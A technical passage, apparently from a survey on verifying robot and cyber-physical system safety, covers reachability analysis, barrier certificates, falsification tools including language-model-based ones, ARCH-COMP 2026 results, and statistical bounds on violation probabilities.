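Suppose the robot drives along a wall and its planner holds the estimated distance at 0.8 metres. In the normal mode the estimate is off by at most 0.05 metres, so the true distance is always at least 0.75 metres, which meets the half-metre requirement. In the degraded mode the error can grow by another 0.01 metres every second. After t seconds the true distance could be as low as 0.75 − 0.01t metres, which falls below 0.5 after 25 seconds. The proof therefore works only if the robot stops or regains an accurate position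 estimate within 25 seconds of entering the degraded mode.

The states in which a mode switch can happen form a *guard set*, such as all positions where the laser has too few walls to match. The program intersects the reachable set with the guard set, applies any sudden change in state that comes with the switch, and continues from there in the new mode. It also continues the calculation in the old mode for runs that have not switched.

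If localisation can fail at any time, each of the 60 steps starts a new degraded branch. If the robot can also recover at any time, the number of branches can double with every step. Programs therefore merge branches by enclosing several sets in one larger set. Along the wall this adds no states, because the branch that failed first already contains all the others, but usually the larger set includes states that were in none of the branches. Kochdumper and Althoff (2020) note that merging sets and computing their intersections with the guard both take a lot of computation when the state has many variables. One method they describe slows the motion near the guard so that only one step's set meets it, which removes the need to merge. Another maps the reachable set straight onto the guard, which also avoids computing the intersection.

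All of this assumes that the disturbances have limits. Gaussian noise has none, so a set that contains every possible state would soon fill the hall. In *Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) separate the noise from the rest of the motion. They calculate a radius r such that a noisy run stays within r of the corresponding noise-free run at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. They then shrink the region allowed by each predicate by r. If all noise-free runs satisfy this stricter formula, a noisy run satisfies the original with probability at least 1 − δ. Analysts can also estimate reachable sets from recorded runs, which gives a statistical guarantee.

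In one example, a robot had to avoid a circular obstacle, reach a goal area and stay there for 10 steps, all within 100 steps. It could start anywhere in a small square, and was subject to a bounded push and random noise. An existing reachability program proved the stricter formula, which meant the robot would succeed with a probability of at least 0.9999.

The radius grows very slowly as δ shrinks. By the formula, reducing δ from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million over 100 steps widens the radius by less than 30 per cent. However, the radius grows in proportion to the noise. If a degraded mode has ten times the noise of the normal mode, it needs a radius ten times as large, so one calculated from normal noise alone is too small to be useful in that mode.

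### Neural networks in the loop

Many robots use a neural network to choose their movements. Each unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and applies a simple function to it, often max(0, z), known as a *ReLU*. To include the network in a reachability analysis, a program has to work out which outputs the network can produce for a whole set of inputs.

The simplest way is to pass intervals through the network one unit at a time. Consider a tiny network with the output

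u = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

for x between −1 and 1. The output is just the absolute value of x, so it lies between 0 and 1. Each of the two units ranges from 0 to 1, and adding these intervals gives 0 to 2. The calculation has lost track of the fact that both units depend on the same x and cannot both be large.

Splitting the input at zero removes the error, because on each half one of the units is 0. Bounding each unit by a straight line in x instead of a number also removes it. On this interval max(0, x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and max(0, −x) is at most (1 − x)/2. These two bounds add up to 1, the correct upper limit. CROWN-Reach, a program from the University of Illinois, uses linear bounds like these.

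Errors accumulate because the controller acts repeatedly. Suppose a robot's deviation from its path is x, the controller outputs u = −0.5x, and the next deviation is x + u, so each step halves the deviation. If x starts between −1 and 1, then u is between −0.5 and 0.5, and a program that treats them as unrelated intervals computes a next deviation between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps its interval extends to about 58 on either side, while every real run is within 0.001 of the path. Practical tools track how u depends on x, but only approximately, so the error still grows, though more slowly.

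### The 2026 competition

ARCH, a workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems, holds an annual friendly competition. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the results for neural-network controllers, where four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. In one benchmark, a robot starts in a square of side 0.2 centred on the point (3, 3). It must reach a goal area around the origin after 6 seconds and avoid a square obstacle between the start and the goal. The robot's network has two hidden layers of 64 units and picks a new action every 0.2 seconds.

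The organisers supplied two versions of this network. One came from ordinary reinforcement learning. The other came from training on whole sets of states instead of single points, to make it more robust. The times for a successful proof were:

| Tool | Ordinary network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s | 22 s |
| JuliaReach | no proof | 7.6 s |
| immrax | no result listed | 33 s |

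CORA could prove the ordinary network safe only by repeatedly splitting the initial set. CROWN-Reach split the set into 640 pieces for the ordinary network and 25 for the robust one. Both networks avoid the obstacle, but the robust one is easier to analyse, so a developer who wants a proof has good reason to think about verification during training. The immrax figure is for a slightly different problem, in which the network acts continuously.

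A spacecraft-docking benchmark remains unsolved in its original form. Simulated runs looked stable, but Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA's reachable set "explodes over time". They attribute this to the requirement, a speed limit that rises with the distance to the other spacecraft, because speed and distance are both nonlinear functions of the state variables. JuliaReach found a proof after halving the range of initial speeds. In another benchmark, a controller balances a pole on a cart and acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, so error can build up over about 500 rounds. CORA found a proof only after shrinking the range of each initial variable to 40 per cent of its original size.

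The set of proved, refuted and open cases has hardly changed since 2025, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them. None of the networks has more than a thousand neurons or more than 12 inputs, so these results do not extend to a robot that steers from camera images. The problems for linear motion without a neural network are much larger, such as a vibrating beam with 200 to 2,000 state variables (Althoff, 2026). Mode switches are still uncommon in the benchmarks. Only two of the seven in the nonlinear category have any hybrid features (Geretti, 2026).

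### Barrier certificates

A *barrier certificate* proves avoidance without following runs through time. In a model without noise, it is a function B of the state that is below 1 in every starting state, is at least 1 everywhere in the unsafe region, and never increases along a run. No run can then reach the unsafe region, because B would have to increase to get there.

With random noise, B may sometimes increase, and the conditions limit its average instead:

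- B(x) ≥ 0 for every state x
- B(x) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state x
- E[B(x′)] ≤ B(x) + c for every safe state x, where x′ is the random next state and E is the average over the noise

The probability of a violation within T steps is then at most B(x₀) + cT, where x₀ is the initial state.

This bound follows from the backward recursion. With no steps left, V₀ is 1 on the unsafe set, where B is at least 1, and 0 elsewhere, so V₀ ≤ B. If V_(k−1) ≤ B + c(k − 1), then for a safe state x, V_k(x) is the average of V_(k−1)(x′), which is at most E[B(x′)] + c(k − 1). By the third condition, this is at most B(x) + ck. Repeating the step T times gives V_T ≤ B + cT. A barrier certificate therefore gives an upper bound on the exact probability of reaching the unsafe set without calculating that probability for every state.

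Take a robot whose deviation from its path follows x′ = 0.5x + w, where w is bell-curve noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01. The unsafe set is |x| ≥ 1, and the robot starts at x = 0. Try B(x) = x². It is never negative and is at least 1 on the unsafe set. Its average after one step is

E[B(x′)] = 0.25x² + 0.0001

which is at most x² + 0.0001, so c = 0.0001. Over 60 steps the bound is 0 + 60 × 0.0001 = 0.006.

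The true probability is far smaller than the bound. The deviation's standard deviation never exceeds 0.0116, so reaching 1 would take a fluctuation of more than 86 standard deviations. The probability of such a fluctuation within 60 steps is below 10^−1,600. The bound is valid, but someone who read it as an estimate would expect six violations in every thousand runs.

This looseness is called *conservatism*, and here it comes from the choice of B. With B(x) = x⁴, the smallest possible c is 0.000000036, and the bound falls to about 0.000002. A function that stays flatter near the path and rises more steeply towards the unsafe set gives a bound closer to the true probability.

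Computers usually search among polynomials with unknown coefficients, turning each condition into a requirement that some polynomial is never negative. This is hard to check directly, so the program checks the stronger condition that the polynomial is a sum of squares. In the example, the third condition for x² requires 0.75x² + (c − 0.0001) to be non-negative, and it is a sum of squares whenever c is at least 0.0001. Finding suitable coefficients is then a convex optimisation problem, for which efficient methods exist, but the problem grows quickly with the degree and the number of variables.

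### One function for each mode

In a system with modes, B can be a different function in each. Every one of them must be non-negative and at least 1 on the unsafe set, and the average must now include the next mode. If p is the probability that localisation fails in a given step, the condition for the normal mode is

(1 − p) E[B_normal(x′)] + p E[B_degraded(x′)] ≤ B_normal(x) + c

and a matching condition applies to the degraded mode.

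Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 in the normal mode and 0.1 in the degraded mode, p is 0.000001, and localisation never recovers. The crudest choice is to set B_degraded to 1 everywhere, which counts every loss of localisation as a violation. With B_normal = x⁴, the bound for a run that starts in the normal mode at x = 0 is about 0.000062. Nearly all of that is the probability of losing localisation during the 60 steps.

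A better function for the degraded mode lowers the bound. At the larger noise level, x⁴ rises by at most 0.00036 per step on average, so B_degraded can be x⁴ + 0.00036k, where k is the number of steps left. A robot that loses localisation near the middle of its path now contributes at most about 0.02 instead of 1, and the bound for a run that starts in the normal mode falls to 0.0000028. The rare mode still needs its own function and proof, but p determines how much a crude function loosens the bound.

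### Obstacles that move

This last function depends on time, and time dependence also helps with moving obstacles. *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) compares two ways to handle them. One adds each obstacle's position to the state. The unsafe set then no longer changes with time, because it consists of all states in which the robot and an obstacle overlap, but every obstacle adds variables.

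The alternative is a separate function B(x, k) for each number of steps left. It must be at least 1 wherever an obstacle is at that moment, and the third condition becomes

E[B(x′, k − 1)] ≤ B(x, k) + c_k

The violation probability is at most B(x₀, T) plus the sum of the c_k. This bound requires finding more functions, but each can be simpler because it doesn't have to work for every time step.

The researchers tested both methods and an earlier one that interpolates between certificates, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. The table gives the highest probability of staying safe for 10 steps that each method could guarantee.

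| Benchmark | Obstacles added to the state | Interpolation | One function per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator, one obstacle | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| Oscillator, two obstacles | 0.13 | out of time | 0.73 |
| Quadrotor drone, one obstacle | 0.21 | out of time | 0.95 |

The new method took 28 seconds for the oscillator with one obstacle and about 12 minutes for the drone. In simulations, the share of safe runs was close to the guaranteed value.

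The guarantees can still be conservative. For the oscillator with one obstacle, the method guaranteed 0.81 over 10 steps but only 0.65 over five. A run that is safe for 10 steps is also safe for the first five, so the five-step probability must be at least 0.81, and the lower figure reflects a poor certificate. The guarantees are also far from the rates that matter in the hall. A guarantee of 0.95 still allows one violation in 20 runs, while the robot violates its requirement about once in 37,000. The comparison is not quite fair because the benchmarks have much stronger noise, but they don't test whether the method can certify such small probabilities.

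### When no certificate turns up

If a search for a certificate fails, the system may be unsafe, or the search may have been too narrow. Two papers by Bai Xue reduce this ambiguity for reach-avoid requirements without a deadline. *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (Xue, 2026) covers systems whose noise spreads out the next state enough that no tiny region receives much of the probability. It proves that a polynomial certificate exists if the success probability is strictly above the required threshold from every initial state. For polynomial systems, a sum-of-squares search will find one once the degree is high enough. *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-like Conditions for Continuous-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (Xue, 2026) proves a similar result for continuous time.

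In practice, a failed search is still ambiguous, because the polynomial may need a higher degree than a computer can handle. *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) replaces the polynomial with a neural network. The method divides the state space into cells, bounds the network on each cell, and trains the network until the conditions hold everywhere. It works for up to about five state variables.

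For systems with at least ten variables, the method checks the conditions at randomly chosen states. This gives a weaker guarantee that, with high confidence, the conditions hold everywhere except in a small region. If the robot's degraded runs pass through that region, the certificate may not hold for them. However, because the method samples states rather than runs, an analyst who applied it to a robot with modes could draw as many samples from the degraded mode as from the normal one.

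### Rare modes and missing modes

The main advantage of proof over testing is that it can cover a rare mode without the mode having to occur. The degraded mode had its own column in the recursion, its own branch in the reachability analysis and its own barrier function, so these methods would have covered it just as thoroughly whether it occurred in one run in 10,000 or one in 10 billion.

However, a proof covers only what the model contains. The competition has an example with two aircraft, in which nine neural networks advise one pilot to climb or descend. The networks act as modes, because the previous advice determines which one is active. The pilot can respond to the advice with different accelerations. For an initial descent of 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach both proved that the aircraft avoid a near-collision if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration. Both tools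 found a violation when the pilot always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together.

Leaving out a mode has the same effect. Without the degraded mode, the recursion for the hall gives a violation probability of 1 in a million instead of 27 in a million. The arithmetic is still exact, and only comparing the model with the robot's real operation could reveal that a mode is missing.

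## Searching for a violating run

All the proof methods above need equations that a program can analyse. Developers often have only a simulator, which produces a trajectory for any disturbance they feed it. *Falsification* uses the simulator to search for a disturbance that makes the robustness margin negative.

A violating run is a counterexample to the claim that the simulated system always meets its requirement. Anyone with the simulator can replay the run, and engineers can study it to find the fault. Failing to find a violating run does not prove the claim, because the search may not have tried a disturbance that causes a violation.

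### The falsification loop

The search goes like this:

1. Choose a list of numbers x that describes one possible disturbance.
2. Simulate the run f(x) and compute its margin.
3. If the margin is negative, stop and report x.
4. Otherwise, use the margins found so far to propose a new x, and go back to step 2 until the budget of simulations runs out.

This turns testing into an optimisation problem, in which the program minimises the margin over all permitted x. It doesn't need to find the true minimum, since any negative margin indicates a violation.

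*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) illustrates the loop with a simulated car with an automatic gearbox. A common benchmark requirement, AT1, is that the car's speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds. The throttle and brake can vary continuously, so the researchers specify the throttle at seven moments and the brake at three, and join the values with smooth curves. Ten numbers therefore define each run. With full throttle at the first three moments, none afterwards and no braking, the speed peaks at 119.6 within the 20 seconds, a margin of about 0.4. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2, a margin of about −0.2.

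Describing a disturbance by a few numbers limits what the search can find. In the hall, a tester might specify a passer-by's position every 20 seconds and join the points with straight lines. This description cannot represent someone who steps in front of the robot and back within three seconds.

### Choosing the next run

The simplest method, random search, ignores the margins and draws each x independently. Researchers use it as a baseline. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes eight tools designed to do better. These tools competed in the falsification category of the ARCH competition, which also has the proof categories discussed above.

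*Evolutionary search* generates new candidates from the best ones so far. The tool ForeSee uses a version that draws a batch of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and stretches the distribution towards those with the lowest margins. ForeSee also chooses which part of a formula to work on, so that a signal with large values cannot mask the others. ATheNA uses simulated annealing, which changes one candidate at a time and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. ATheNA combines the margin with a second score that an engineer writes by hand for each requirement.

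*Bayesian optimisation* fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the margins found so far. For any untried x, the model gives a predicted margin μ and a standard deviation σ. If m is the lowest margin so far, the expected improvement from trying x is

(m − μ) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), with z = (m − μ)/σ

where Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the density of the standard bell curve. Suppose the lowest margin so far is 0.3. A candidate with a predicted margin of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.05 has an expected improvement of 0.0004. One with a predicted margin of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.4 scores 0.05, so the program tries it first, even though its predicted margin is worse. ConBO-LS, a method of this kind, searches for violations of all the requirements on a model together.

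*Reinforcement learning* trains a neural network to choose the inputs step by step during a run. CRLFal, new in 2026, rewards the network at each step according to how much the system's latest behaviour contributes to a violation. This gives the network more feedback than a single margin at the end of the run.

Other tools build a *surrogate*, a fast approximation of the simulator. ARIsTEO searches the surrogate for a violation and replays it in the full simulator. If the violation is spurious, the tool improves the surrogate and tries again. This is most useful when one simulation takes hours. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2026) treats the search as a route-planning problem and saves time by extending partial runs instead of starting each one from scratch. It reports that this method outperformed the alternatives on a simulated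 car that steers around obstacles with a neural network.

Language models can use information that numerical optimisers ignore, such as the names of the inputs. LLM-Falsifier, a program by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, prompts a language model with the formula, the names and ranges of the inputs, and up to ten recent runs, each with its margin and the moment that determined it. When the researchers gave gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, only unnamed numbers and margins, it found a violation of AT1 in nine of ten trials, after 25.2 simulations on average. When the prompt also included the formula and names such as "throttle" and "speed", it found a violation in all ten trials, after 1.4 simulations on average.

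With the larger gpt-5-mini, LLM-Falsifier ranked first or joint first on 14 of 21 requirements against the tools from the 2025 competition. On six of them, its first simulation violated the requirement in every trial. It did much worse on a magnet-positioning system controlled by a neural network, where it found a violation in one of ten trials with a limit of 100 simulations. Random search found a violation in all ten trials, after 38.6 simulations on average. A language model can use common knowledge, such as the fact that pressing the throttle makes a car go faster, but the names of inputs reveal little about the weak points of a particular neural network.

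### When a small change selects another mode

Margins can guide a search only if similar disturbances tend to have similar margins, and mode switches often break this pattern. Suppose a passer-by stands somewhere along a 20-metre wall in the hall. If they stand between 4.00 and 4.05 metres from the corner, they block part of the laser scan that the robot needs, and localisation becomes degraded. The margin is then −0.1 metres, while for every other position it is 0.3 metres.

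The margin jumps by 0.4 metres when the person moves from 3.99 to 4.00 metres. It is flat everywhere else, so a search cannot use it to locate the violation. The interval covers 1/400 of the wall, and a search that relies on margins is no better than random search at finding it. It can be worse if the robot also passes a little closer to people who stand near 15 metres, because the search will then concentrate there, far from the violation.

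The car benchmark has the same difficulty with gears. Under requirement AT51, a car that shifts into first gear must stay in it for at least 2.5 seconds, and AT54 is the same for fourth gear. Because the gear is a whole number, the margin stays at fixed levels such as 0.5 for many inputs. LLM-Falsifier failed to violate either requirement in ten trials, which Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues attribute to these plateaus. However, it violated the matching requirements for second and third gear in every trial, after about two simulations. Random search also violated those two quickly, so a plateau matters less when violations are common.

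If the tester can observe what triggers a switch, the search can first minimise the distance to the switch. For the robot, it could lower the quality of the laser match until localisation fails, then minimise the clearance. *Towards Concolic Testing for Hybrid Systems* (Kong, Li and colleagues, 2016) instead analyses the model's equations to compute an input that triggers a switch, or to show that none exists. This is slow, so their program does it only for switches that random runs seem unlikely to trigger.

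A tester can also start the simulation in the rare mode, because falsification doesn't depend on how likely a run is. In the hall, one degraded run in five violates the requirement, so random search would need about five simulations instead of about 48,000. The tester then has to check that the robot can reach that starting state, because otherwise the counterexample may be impossible in practice.

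### The 2026 falsification results

Each team in the competition ran its tool ten times per requirement on its own computers, with up to 1,500 simulations each time. The teams then submitted the inputs that caused violations. Khandait replayed them to check that they were within the permitted ranges and violated the requirement.

Replaying the inputs exposed some discrepancies. For example, one benchmark requires the throttle angle to stay below 61.2 degrees, but the file format rounded some inputs just below this limit up to exactly 61.2, so the checker rejected them. Another tool, FalCAuN, reported violations that the checker did not confirm, because FalCAuN ignores some of what happens between time steps.

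These four requirements concern the avoidance of a dangerous state:

- **AT1:** the car's speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds.
- **CCx:** five cars drive in a line, and every gap between neighbours stays above 7.5 for 50 seconds. The search controls only the first car's throttle and brake.
- **CC4:** at every moment in the first 65 seconds, a five-second period in which the last two cars are at least 8 apart begins within the next 30 seconds.
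- **F16:** a fighter aircraft's automatic recovery system keeps its altitude above zero for 15 seconds. The search chooses the initial roll, pitch and yaw.

Most benchmarks have a version with *free* inputs, where teams decide how to describe the signals, and one with *constrained* inputs, where the organisers fix the format, such as a throttle setting that can change every five seconds. The table shows how many times out of ten trials each method found a violation with constrained inputs. Where a method succeeded in at least eight trials, the average number of simulations is in brackets.

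| Method | AT1 | CCx | CC4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| ARIsTEO | 0 | 8 (231.4) | 0 |
| ATheNA | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| CRLFal | 10 (30.7) | 10 (39.8) | 8 (43.6) |
| ForeSee | 8 (472.6) | 10 (102.3) | 8 (522.8) |
| GLLMPro | 10 (1) | no result | no result |
| ConBO-LS | 5 | 10 (244.2) | 1 |

On AT1, random search used its full budget of 15,000 simulations without finding a violation, while CRLFal needed about 31 simulations per trial. GLLMPro, which uses GPT-5 to propose inputs, found a violation with its first simulation every time. Violations are rare because even full throttle without braking exceeds the limit by only 0.2, so a violating input has to be very close to that extreme. ATheNA's handwritten score favoured high throttle and little braking, but its search never got close enough.

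The averages are only a rough guide to effort. Khandait and colleagues say that the averages exclude unsuccessful trials, but ConBO-LS has a mean of 1,387.3 and a median of 1,500 for its single success on CC4, where the two should be equal. The figures would fit if someone had counted the nine failures as 1,500 simulations each and the success had taken 373. The simulation counts also leave out preparation. ATheNA's team reverse-engineered each model to write its scores, and the team behind FlexiFal, another surrogate-based tool, chose some settings by trial and error. GPT-5 may have had a different advantage, because these benchmarks have been public for years and could be in its training data.

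On the F16 benchmark, each of the four reported entries found a violation of the requirement in all ten trials, taking 46 to 389 simulations on average. The checker does not yet support this model, so nobody has independently confirmed those violations.

The way inputs are described can matter as much as the search method. On AT51, ConBO-LS found a violation in all ten trials when the throttle and brake settings changed in steps, after 10.1 simulations on average, but in none of ten when it joined the settings with smooth curves. Results also depend on which tools enter. Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP 2025*, report that FReaK, a surrogate-based tool, found a violation of CC4 in every trial with either type of input, but it did not take part in 2026.

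### Part-X and its upper bounds of zero

Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, ask what a tester can conclude when a search finds nothing. Their algorithm estimates the *falsification volume*, which is the share of the permitted inputs that violate the requirement. It treats the inputs as a box with one dimension for each number in x, and proceeds as follows:

1. Simulate a set of points in the box, then add more where the expected improvement is high.
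2. Fit a Gaussian process to the margins, which gives a range of plausible margins at every point.
3. If the whole range is positive everywhere in the box, classify the box as satisfying the requirement. If the whole range is negative everywhere, classify it as violating.
4. Otherwise, cut the box in half and repeat the process on each half.

The algorithm keeps testing boxes it has already classified and can reclassify them. It stops when it has used up its simulations or when the undecided boxes are too small to divide. Each box has its own Gaussian process, so a jump in the margin between two boxes does not distort the model in either.

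Part-X worked well on an earlier version of the F16 benchmark, which has only three input dimensions. When the aircraft started at 2,300 feet, Part-X estimated a falsification volume of 0.000687, and 250,000 random simulations gave 0.000679. At 2,338.4 feet, random sampling found no violations, while Part-X found at least one violation in 4 of 50 repetitions.

In the 2026 competition, Part-X could run up to 2,000 simulations per trial and reported 95 per cent confidence bounds on the falsification volume. Several of its upper bounds were zero even though it or another method found violations.

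| Requirement | Inputs | Part-X trials with a violation | Part-X upper bound | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | constrained | 10 | 0.00056 | CRLFal: 10 |
| AT52 (second gear) | constrained | 10 | 0 | random search: 10 |
| CCx | free | 9 | 0 | random search: 7 |
| CCx | constrained | 10 | 0 | random search: 6 |
| CC4 | constrained | 0 | 0 | CRLFal and ForeSee: 8 each |
| F16 | initial angles | 0 | 0 | all reported entries: 10 |

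The upper bounds of zero for CCx with constrained inputs and for AT52 are wrong. One violation alone would not contradict them, because a single point has no volume, but random search has no chance of hitting a region without volume and it found violations of both requirements. It found violations of CCx in six of ten trials, or about one in 1,400 simulations. On AT52 it needed 74 simulations on average, which suggests that more than 1 per cent of the inputs violate the requirement.

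The bounds can also be too high. For AT51 with constrained inputs, Part-X estimated the falsification volume at between 22 and 59 per cent. Random search needed 20.5 simulations on average to find a violation, which suggests a volume of about 5 per cent if both methods sampled from the same input box. Khandait and colleagues publish the bounds but decline to analyse them in depth.

The example of the passer-by at the wall shows how an upper bound of zero can arise. If Part-X simulates 40 random positions, there is about a 90 per cent chance that they all miss the 5-centimetre interval, which makes every margin 0.3. The Gaussian process's uncertainty is estimated from how much the margins vary, so it predicts 0.3 everywhere with no uncertainty, and Part-X classifies the whole wall as safe. Pedrielli and colleagues prove limits on how much volume Part-X misclassifies, but they assume that the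 Gaussian process's parameters are known in advance. Here Part-X has to estimate them from points that all missed the violation.

Repeating the algorithm may not reveal the mistake. In the F16 experiments, Pedrielli and colleagues computed the confidence bounds from 50 repetitions. If the competition entry computed its bounds the same way from its ten trials, ten estimates of zero would have a mean of zero and no spread, so the upper bound would also be zero. Such a bound accounts for differences among the estimates but not for any error they share.

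Small regions are even harder to find when there are many inputs. With constrained inputs, the car-spacing benchmarks have 20 throttle settings and 20 brake settings, so the box has 40 dimensions. Halving each dimension once would produce about a trillion smaller boxes. Part-X runs at least 20 simulations in each new undecided box, so a budget of 2,000 simulations covers at most 100 boxes.

Even an exact falsification volume can differ from the violation probability, because all inputs in the box count equally towards the volume, however rarely they occur in operation. Suppose one input is the quality of the laser match, from 0 to 1, and localisation is degraded at values below 0.6. Degraded runs then fill 60 per cent of the box, and if a fifth of them violate the requirement, the falsification volume is about 12 per cent. If only one run in 10,000 is degraded in operation, the violation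 probability is about 0.002 per cent.

### Searching for collisions with a commercial truck

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested driving software from the trucking company Torc Robotics in simulation. In the main scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while random errors distort the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The errors follow a bell curve that widens with the vehicle's distance from the truck. When the vehicle is 50 metres ahead, the standard deviation along the road is 2 metres.

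In 2,000 ordinary random simulations, the truck never collided. A simple driver model often used as a baseline collided in 40.1 per cent of its runs. The team then tried two methods that learn which errors cause collisions.

*Adaptive stress testing* uses reinforcement learning to choose the position error at every time step. More likely errors earn a higher reward, and a run that ends without a collision receives a penalty that grows with the smallest distance between the vehicles.

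*Diffusion-based failure sampling* trains a generative model on sequences of errors. It simulates a batch of sequences, keeps the 30 per cent that bring the vehicles closest together, retrains the model on those, and repeats.

The researchers gave each method 1,000 training runs and then evaluated it on 300 new runs. Adaptive stress testing caused collisions in 94.6 per cent of the new runs, and diffusion-based sampling in 3.1 per cent. The nine collisions from diffusion-based sampling involved much more plausible errors, with an average log-probability of −1,491, compared with −2,870 for adaptive stress testing. Adaptive stress testing also tended to repeat similar patterns, a problem known as *mode collapse* (here "mode" means a type of failure). A developer who wants one counterexample quickly would prefer adaptive stress testing, while diffusion-based sampling is better suited to finding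 which failures are likely.

A collision in simulation does not always mean the software made a bad decision. In four of the nine collisions, the truck physically could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

Both methods deliberately choose errors that cause collisions, so neither 94.6 nor 3.1 per cent is a violation probability. Estimating that probability from such runs requires weighting each one by how likely its errors are, as importance sampling does. The result would still apply only to the assumed distribution of errors. Warner and colleagues chose a bell curve meant to represent the largest errors that a safety specification would allow, rather than measuring the truck's sensors. They also did not test whether the collisions would happen on a real road.

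## Estimating violation probability and robustness from independent runs

A simulator can also draw every disturbance from the density p(x) itself, so that dangerous runs occur only as often as they would in operation. In this method, plain *Monte Carlo* estimation, the share of runs that violate the requirement estimates the violation probability without any weighting. *Statistical model checking* applies the method to temporal logic. A program generates random runs, checks each one against a formula and adds a statistical guarantee to the result. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) explain in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* that the program never has to store the model's full set of states, so it can handle models too large for an exhaustive search.

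### Counting violations

If k of N independent runs violate the requirement, the estimate is

p̂ = k/N

Each run counts as 1 with probability p and as 0 otherwise, which gives it a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging over N independent runs divides the variance by N, so the standard error of p̂ is √(p(1 − p)/N). The *relative error* is the standard error divided by p:

√((1 − p)/(Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np)

Np is the expected number of violations, so a relative error of 10 per cent requires about 100 violations, however rare they are. The number of state variables does not appear in the formula, so a robot in a crowd needs no more runs than one in an empty hall with the same violation probability.

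In the simplest model of the hall, where each run keeps the mode it starts in, the violation probability is 2.1 in 100,000.

| Runs | Expected violations | Chance of seeing none | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.21 | 81% | 218% |
| 100,000 | 2.1 | 12% | 69% |
| 1,000,000 | 21 | below 1 in a billion | 22% |
| 4,800,000 | 100 | practically zero | 10% |

At 60 seconds per crossing, 4.8 million runs amount to nine years of driving. A simulator that runs 100 times faster than real time would need about a month.

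### When no run fails

A tester who simulates 10,000 crossings will most likely see no violations and estimate the probability as zero. The usual textbook interval is no help, because it estimates the standard error from the same sample:

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/N)

With p̂ = 0, the interval contains only zero. For the robot in the hall, this supposed 95 per cent interval contains the true probability in only 19 per cent of samples of this size. Budde and colleagues call a method *sound* if its intervals contain the true value at least as often as stated, whatever that value is. They found that many statistical model checkers use unsound methods, often because they rely on a bell-curve approximation like this one.

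An exact bound comes from asking how large p could be without making the result too surprising. N runs contain no violation with probability (1 − p)^N. The upper bound at 95 per cent confidence is the p for which this falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 10,000 runs, the bound is 3 in 10,000, about 14 times the true probability. A robot that never violated the requirement would get the same bound, since the bound depends only on the number of runs.

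The tester needs about 30,000 runs without a violation to show that the violation probability is at most 1 in 10,000. The robot in the hall has a violation probability well below that limit, but only a 53 per cent chance of completing 30,000 runs without a violation.

The *Clopper-Pearson interval* extends the same reasoning to any observed number of violations, k. For a confidence level of 1 − δ, its upper end is the violation probability at which k or fewer violations would occur with probability δ/2, and its lower end is the one at which k or more would occur with probability δ/2. With no violations, splitting δ this way changes the 3 in the bound to 3.7. For 21 violations in a million runs, the 95 per cent interval goes from 1.3 to 3.2 in 100,000. Budde and colleagues recommend this interval, and *What Are the Odds?* (2024) proves that an alternative from the verification literature is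 never narrower.

### Choosing the number of runs in advance

Okamoto proved in 1959 that p̂ exceeds p by ε or more with a probability of at most e^(−2Nε²). The same limit applies to an estimate that is too low by ε or more. If the two limits together may not exceed δ, the number of runs must satisfy

N ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)

This is usually known as the Hoeffding bound, after a more general inequality by Wassily Hoeffding.

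An error ε is useful only if it is smaller than the violation probability. With ε = 1 in 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 18 billion runs, or 35,000 years of driving. The number is so high because the formula has to hold for every p, including p = 0.5, where the variance of a single run is about 12,000 times as large as in the hall. If the tester already knew p was close to 2.1 in 100,000, roughly 800,000 runs would give the same precision.

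Budde and colleagues describe a way to benefit from such knowledge without assuming it. The tester uses part of δ to estimate a rough interval for p, then calculates the size of the main sample from the worst case in that interval.

The Hoeffding bound is also loose when the runs are already complete. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the Clopper-Pearson interval always lies inside the Hoeffding interval for the same data. With 21 violations in a million runs, the upper limit on the violation probability is 138 in 100,000 under Hoeffding and 3.2 in 100,000 under Clopper-Pearson.

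Budde and colleagues warn that computing the interval after every run and stopping as soon as it is narrow enough invalidates the guarantee, even for Clopper-Pearson, because the interval's width depends on the estimate. When violations are rare, the interval narrows fastest in samples that happen to contain few of them, so this stopping rule tends to give estimates that are too low.

### Testing against a threshold

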